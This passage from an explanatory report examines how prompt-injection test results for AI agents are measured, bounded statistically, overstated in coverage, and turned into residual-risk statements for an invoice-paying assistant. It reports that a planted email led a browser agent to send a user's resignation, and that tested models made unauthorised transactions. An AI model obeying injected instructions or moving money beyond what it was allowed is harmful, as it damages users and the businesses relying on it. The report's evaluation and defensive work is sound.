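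$$(1-p)^{129} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/129} \approx 0.023.$$

If more than 2.3 per cent of scenarios were vulnerable, a test with no successful attacks would occur less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives nearly the same upper limit. By this rule, lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 scenarios without a successful attack.

Counting all 1,290 attempts would wrongly lower the limit to 0.23 per cent, because ten attempts at the same scenario are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Without safeguards, all the successful attacks on Opus 5 fell in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Anthropic also ran the test with the model's extended thinking switched off, again with no successes, but it used the same scenarios, so the two runs can't be counted as 258 separate scenarios.

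The scenarios may also resemble each other. Help Net Security reports on researchers who compared two automated attack tools, which produced 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks. A small model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack than one trained on the smaller collection, failing on 19 of 40 hard tasks compared with 11. The researchers think this was at least partly because the tools kept reusing a few tricks with new wording. One tool passed its own variety check by changing capital letters. Forty tasks is a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried.

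If the 129 browser scenarios relied on only 20 different tricks, and each trick either always worked or never did, the test would amount to 20 independent trials. The upper limit would then be 14 per cent instead of 2.3 per cent. The number 20 is invented, but the example shows how much the limit depends on the scenarios being independent.

The harder problem is that these scenarios are not a random sample of the ones users will face. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always encounters the attack, and the attacks came from professional red-teamers. Most web pages contain no attack, so the share of ordinary browsing sessions that end in a hijack could be far below 2.3 per cent.

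A determined attacker's success rate could be far above the bound. If 1 per cent of possible scenarios were vulnerable, a system would still pass the 129-scenario test 27 per cent of the time. An attacker who finds one of the vulnerable scenarios can use it repeatedly, and nearly all his attacks may succeed. The bound therefore applies only to new scenarios chosen the way Anthropic chose these.

A test in which outsiders choose their own targets would help. Anthropic had reported results from live bug bounties for earlier models but was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the system card.

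OpenAI has published a good example of how to report a test that found no violations. After GPT-6 Astra left alone two out-of-bounds services planted in its hacking exercises, OpenAI wrote that this "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary", because two planted services in one kind of exercise provide limited evidence about other tasks.

### Overclaims in both directions

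The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* goes well beyond its source. The headline credits the model alone with a result that depended on auto mode. An accurate version would be:

Anthropic tested its own model, Claude Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attack attempts at each. Attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode on.

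The evidence supports the comparison in the headline of Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Attacks on the previous Opus model succeeded several times as often in the same browser test. About a year earlier, PYMNTS described a success rate of about 1 per cent against an Anthropic browser agent as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem.

In the system card, Anthropic makes a smaller overclaim when it writes that auto mode's two layers "fail independently" because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. Checking different things doesn't prove independence, since one well-written email might fool both layers. The browser results can't show it either, because they compare using neither layer with using both.

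It is just as easy to exaggerate the danger by treating a forecast as an established fact. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it was optimistic that developers could keep reducing the risk. Its evidence was a new class of attacks that its automated attacker had found against its browser agent. In one, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. This shows that the agent was vulnerable at the time, but the prediction about all future agents is an informed forecast.

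VentureBeat turned it into "The threat is now officially permanent." It also reported that sophisticated defences can't offer deterministic guarantees, whereas OpenAI had called such guarantees "challenging". The article has a similar problem with its own survey of 100 technical decision-makers. It reports that 65.3 per cent either had no dedicated defence or couldn't confirm whether they had one, then describes nearly two-thirds of organisations as operating without one. A fairer version of the main claim would be:

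OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection, but that developers can keep making attacks rarer and harder to carry out. Ordinary software can already guarantee some limits on what a misled agent does.

The exaggeration leads to bad advice. VentureBeat, for example, concluded that detection matters more than prevention, but when a bank can't recall a payment, a rule that blocks it is much more useful than an alert the next morning.

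David C, writing for the NCSC, put it more carefully when he said it is "very possible" that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be". The comparison makes the claim precise, and he leaves open how rare successful attacks might become.

### Why developers' figures can't be ranked

VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed about prompt injection by spring 2026 and found that no two had measured the same thing. The table combines some of those disclosures with later ones from Anthropic and OpenAI.

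| Developer and system | Test | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser environments, auto mode on | Scenarios broken within ten tries | 0% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Known attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services | Robustness score, where higher is better | 0.963 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 recorded attacks from Gray Swan, safeguards on | Estimated chance of a success within 15 tries | 8.5% |
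| Google, Gemini 3 | None published | None | None |
| Meta, guardrails for Llama models | AgentDojo's 97 tasks | Attack success with two guardrails on | 1.75% |

Ranking the systems by the last column would be meaningless because the figures come from different tests. GPT-5.5's score of 0.963 corresponds to a failure rate of 3.7 per cent, the same as Opus 5's in the browser without safeguards, but GPT-5.5 was tested against known attacks and Opus 5 against professional red-teamers' attacks in a different setting. Google published no figure, so it has no bad result to compare. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's figures were the highest that spring partly because it had disclosed so much more than the others, and advised buyers to treat a missing figure as a missing test.

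Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's own results for three versions of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic tested the same three versions on Gray Swan's recorded attacks.

| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests, attacks that succeeded | Gray Swan's attacks, success within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
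| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |

An operator who chose Luna because it looks safest on OpenAI's test would have picked the model that looks most vulnerable of the three on the second test. The differences in OpenAI's results are small and may mean little. TechRepublic adds that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

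Tests by outsiders don't settle the matter either. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of business tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, gives attack success rates of 7.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Each rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the order could easily be due to chance. Opus 5 had the lower published rate on Gray Swan's attacks, although the two companies used different collections of attacks. PromptArmor also sells help with this kind of risk, so it benefits when buyers think other benchmarks are too easy.

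Even one developer's figures may not be comparable over time. In May, Anthropic reported that 0.5 per cent of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded with safeguards on. In July, it reported 0.08 per cent for the same model. The rate without safeguards was still 31.5 per cent, so the safeguards had probably changed. An earlier Anthropic browser test gave the attacker 100 tries per environment instead of ten. Both companies have also retired tests on which recent models scored almost perfectly, which is sensible but means later models can't be compared with earlier ones on those tests.

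*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that produced the closest thing to a shared benchmark. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes co-wrote the paper. But when Anthropic used the benchmark, it tested its own models without added safeguards and tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some. It also warned that Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't be compared directly because contestants had developed their attacks against it.

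A fair ranking would require testing every model on the same tasks, with the same number of tries and the same type of safeguards, against an attacker who adapts to each model. For an operator choosing a model, a test on its own tasks is more useful than any published ranking.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out why someone should believe a claim about a system. Engineers have long used them for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants, where nobody can establish safety from a single test. A case has four components, and the invoice assistant's payee rule is a simple example:

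- The claim is that the assistant can't send money to an account outside the approved list.
- The argument is that money can leave only through the payment software, and that the software refuses every unlisted account.
- The evidence is a review of the code, a list of every credential that can move money, and a failed test payment to an unlisted account after each update.
- The assumptions are that the list is correct, that nobody can change it without a second person's approval, and that the bank sends money to the account it receives.

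Reports of test results usually lack an argument for why the evidence supports the claim, and without one, a reader can't tell whether it does. For example, a thousand failed injections would be poor evidence for a claim about what happens after an injection succeeds.

A reviewer's job is to look for a way the evidence could be right and the claim false. For instance, if someone gave the assistant a browser logged in to the bank, the payment software would still pass every test, but the assistant could bypass it by paying through the browser. If the written claim includes the assumption that the assistant has no other way to pay, the operator knows to recheck the claim before adding a browser.

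A well-known weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved, so they tend to collect evidence in its favour. A reviewer from outside the project helps, as does a record of the objections considered and the answers to them.

### What the law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. These include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether a person can get credit. The list would normally cover an agent that scores CVs, but probably not an assistant that pays suppliers.

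Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give users the information they need. It must judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a flattering threshold after seeing the results.

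Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must resist outsiders' attempts to alter its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. The article's list of attacks includes inputs designed to make a model err, which seems to cover prompt injection, though the article doesn't name it. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 also requires them to describe known circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy, robustness or security, much like the exclusions in a sound claim.

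The Act sets no numerical limit on attack success rates, so a rate of 0.2 per cent does not by itself determine whether a system complies. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the system's purpose and on the consequences of a failure.

These duties were due to begin for most high-risk systems in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date applies to systems used for the listed purposes, and the 2028 date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery.

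NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which is voluntary and covers AI in general, calls for organisations to document the risks that remain for a system's buyers and end users after treatment. David C arranged his advice on prompt injection around ETSI TS 104 223, a European technical standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems.

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is specifically about agents and restricts them to low-risk tasks. The invoice assistant's operator therefore couldn't honestly claim to follow it in full, however good the assistant's safeguards were. The operator could state which recommendations it follows and explain why it accepts the risk of departing from the low-risk restriction.

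### A residual-risk table and statement for the invoice assistant

Suppose the operator has combined the safeguards in this way. The assistant can't send email, and it can move money only through the payment software. The software pays only listed accounts, with a cap of £20,000 over any 30 days. It holds any bill for goods that exceeds the purchase order or delivery record by more than 2 per cent. A fixed template defines which invoices are due. Payments above £2,500 wait for the bookkeeper, and each payment has a unique reference that the bank accepts only once. The bookkeeper compares the bank's record with the ledger every working day.

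| Failure | Main safeguard | What remains | Type of evidence | Largest loss in 30 days | Owner | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed injection | Classifier and model training, backed by the payee list and cap | Wrong payments to listed suppliers | Measured rates for the classifier and model, guarantees for the list and cap | £20,000, none of it to unlisted accounts | IT manager | A new model, classifier or tool, or a confirmed injection |
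| Semantic influence | Match against the order and delivery record | Overcharging within the tolerance, and services that nobody can count | A guarantee for goods if the records are right, none for services | About £390 on goods, up to £20,000 on services | Purchasing manager | A disputed bill, or a change to the tolerance |
| Misread request | Fixed template and a preview of payments | Limits that nobody wrote down, such as a dispute with the printer | A guarantee that the template applies, a measured rate for what the bookkeeper notices | £20,000, some of which the company may owe anyway | Bookkeeper | A payment she cancels or corrects |
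| Reasoning error | Calculation by software, unique references and daily reconciliation | Misread service bills, and invoices the assistant skips | Repeated tests on old invoices, a guarantee against reusing a reference | £20,000, plus late fees outside the cap | Finance manager | A mismatch with the bank's record, or a new model |

The £20,000 figures don't add up to £60,000 or more, because all four failures share one cap. The owner of each risk is the person who accepts the remaining risk and has the authority to switch the assistant off without asking permission, so a job title in the table is of little use if its holder lacks that authority.

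The table gives the size of each loss but not its likelihood, which the operator has to estimate from tests on its own invoices. Published rates are a poor substitute. In OpenAI's tests of office work, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions 6.8 per cent of the time, and 4.3 per cent when it had instructions on when to ask for confirmation. For GPT-5.6 Sol the rates were 38.0 and 7.4 per cent. OpenAI deliberately filled those tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, so mistakes should be more common in them than in paying ordinary bills. The results suggest that clear instructions on when to ask are worth having, but that some mistakes will remain.

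Most people who need to know about the risk won't read the table. The operator can give them a short statement instead, such as this one, in which the test results are invented:

> Version 3.2 of the invoice assistant cannot pay an account outside the approved list, or pay more than £20,000 in any 30 days, provided every payment goes through our payment software and the list is correct. It can still pay a listed supplier too much, too early or for disputed work. We tested it against outsiders who could email the company and revise their emails, with 20 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. No attempt caused a wrong payment. If real attacks resemble these, we can be 95 per cent confident that they would succeed in at most 2 per cent of scenarios, but a determined attacker may do better. We did not test dishonest staff, hijacked supplier mailboxes or data leaks. The bookkeeper approves payments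 above £2,500 and checks the bank's record every working day. This statement expires on 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, tools or payment rules change.
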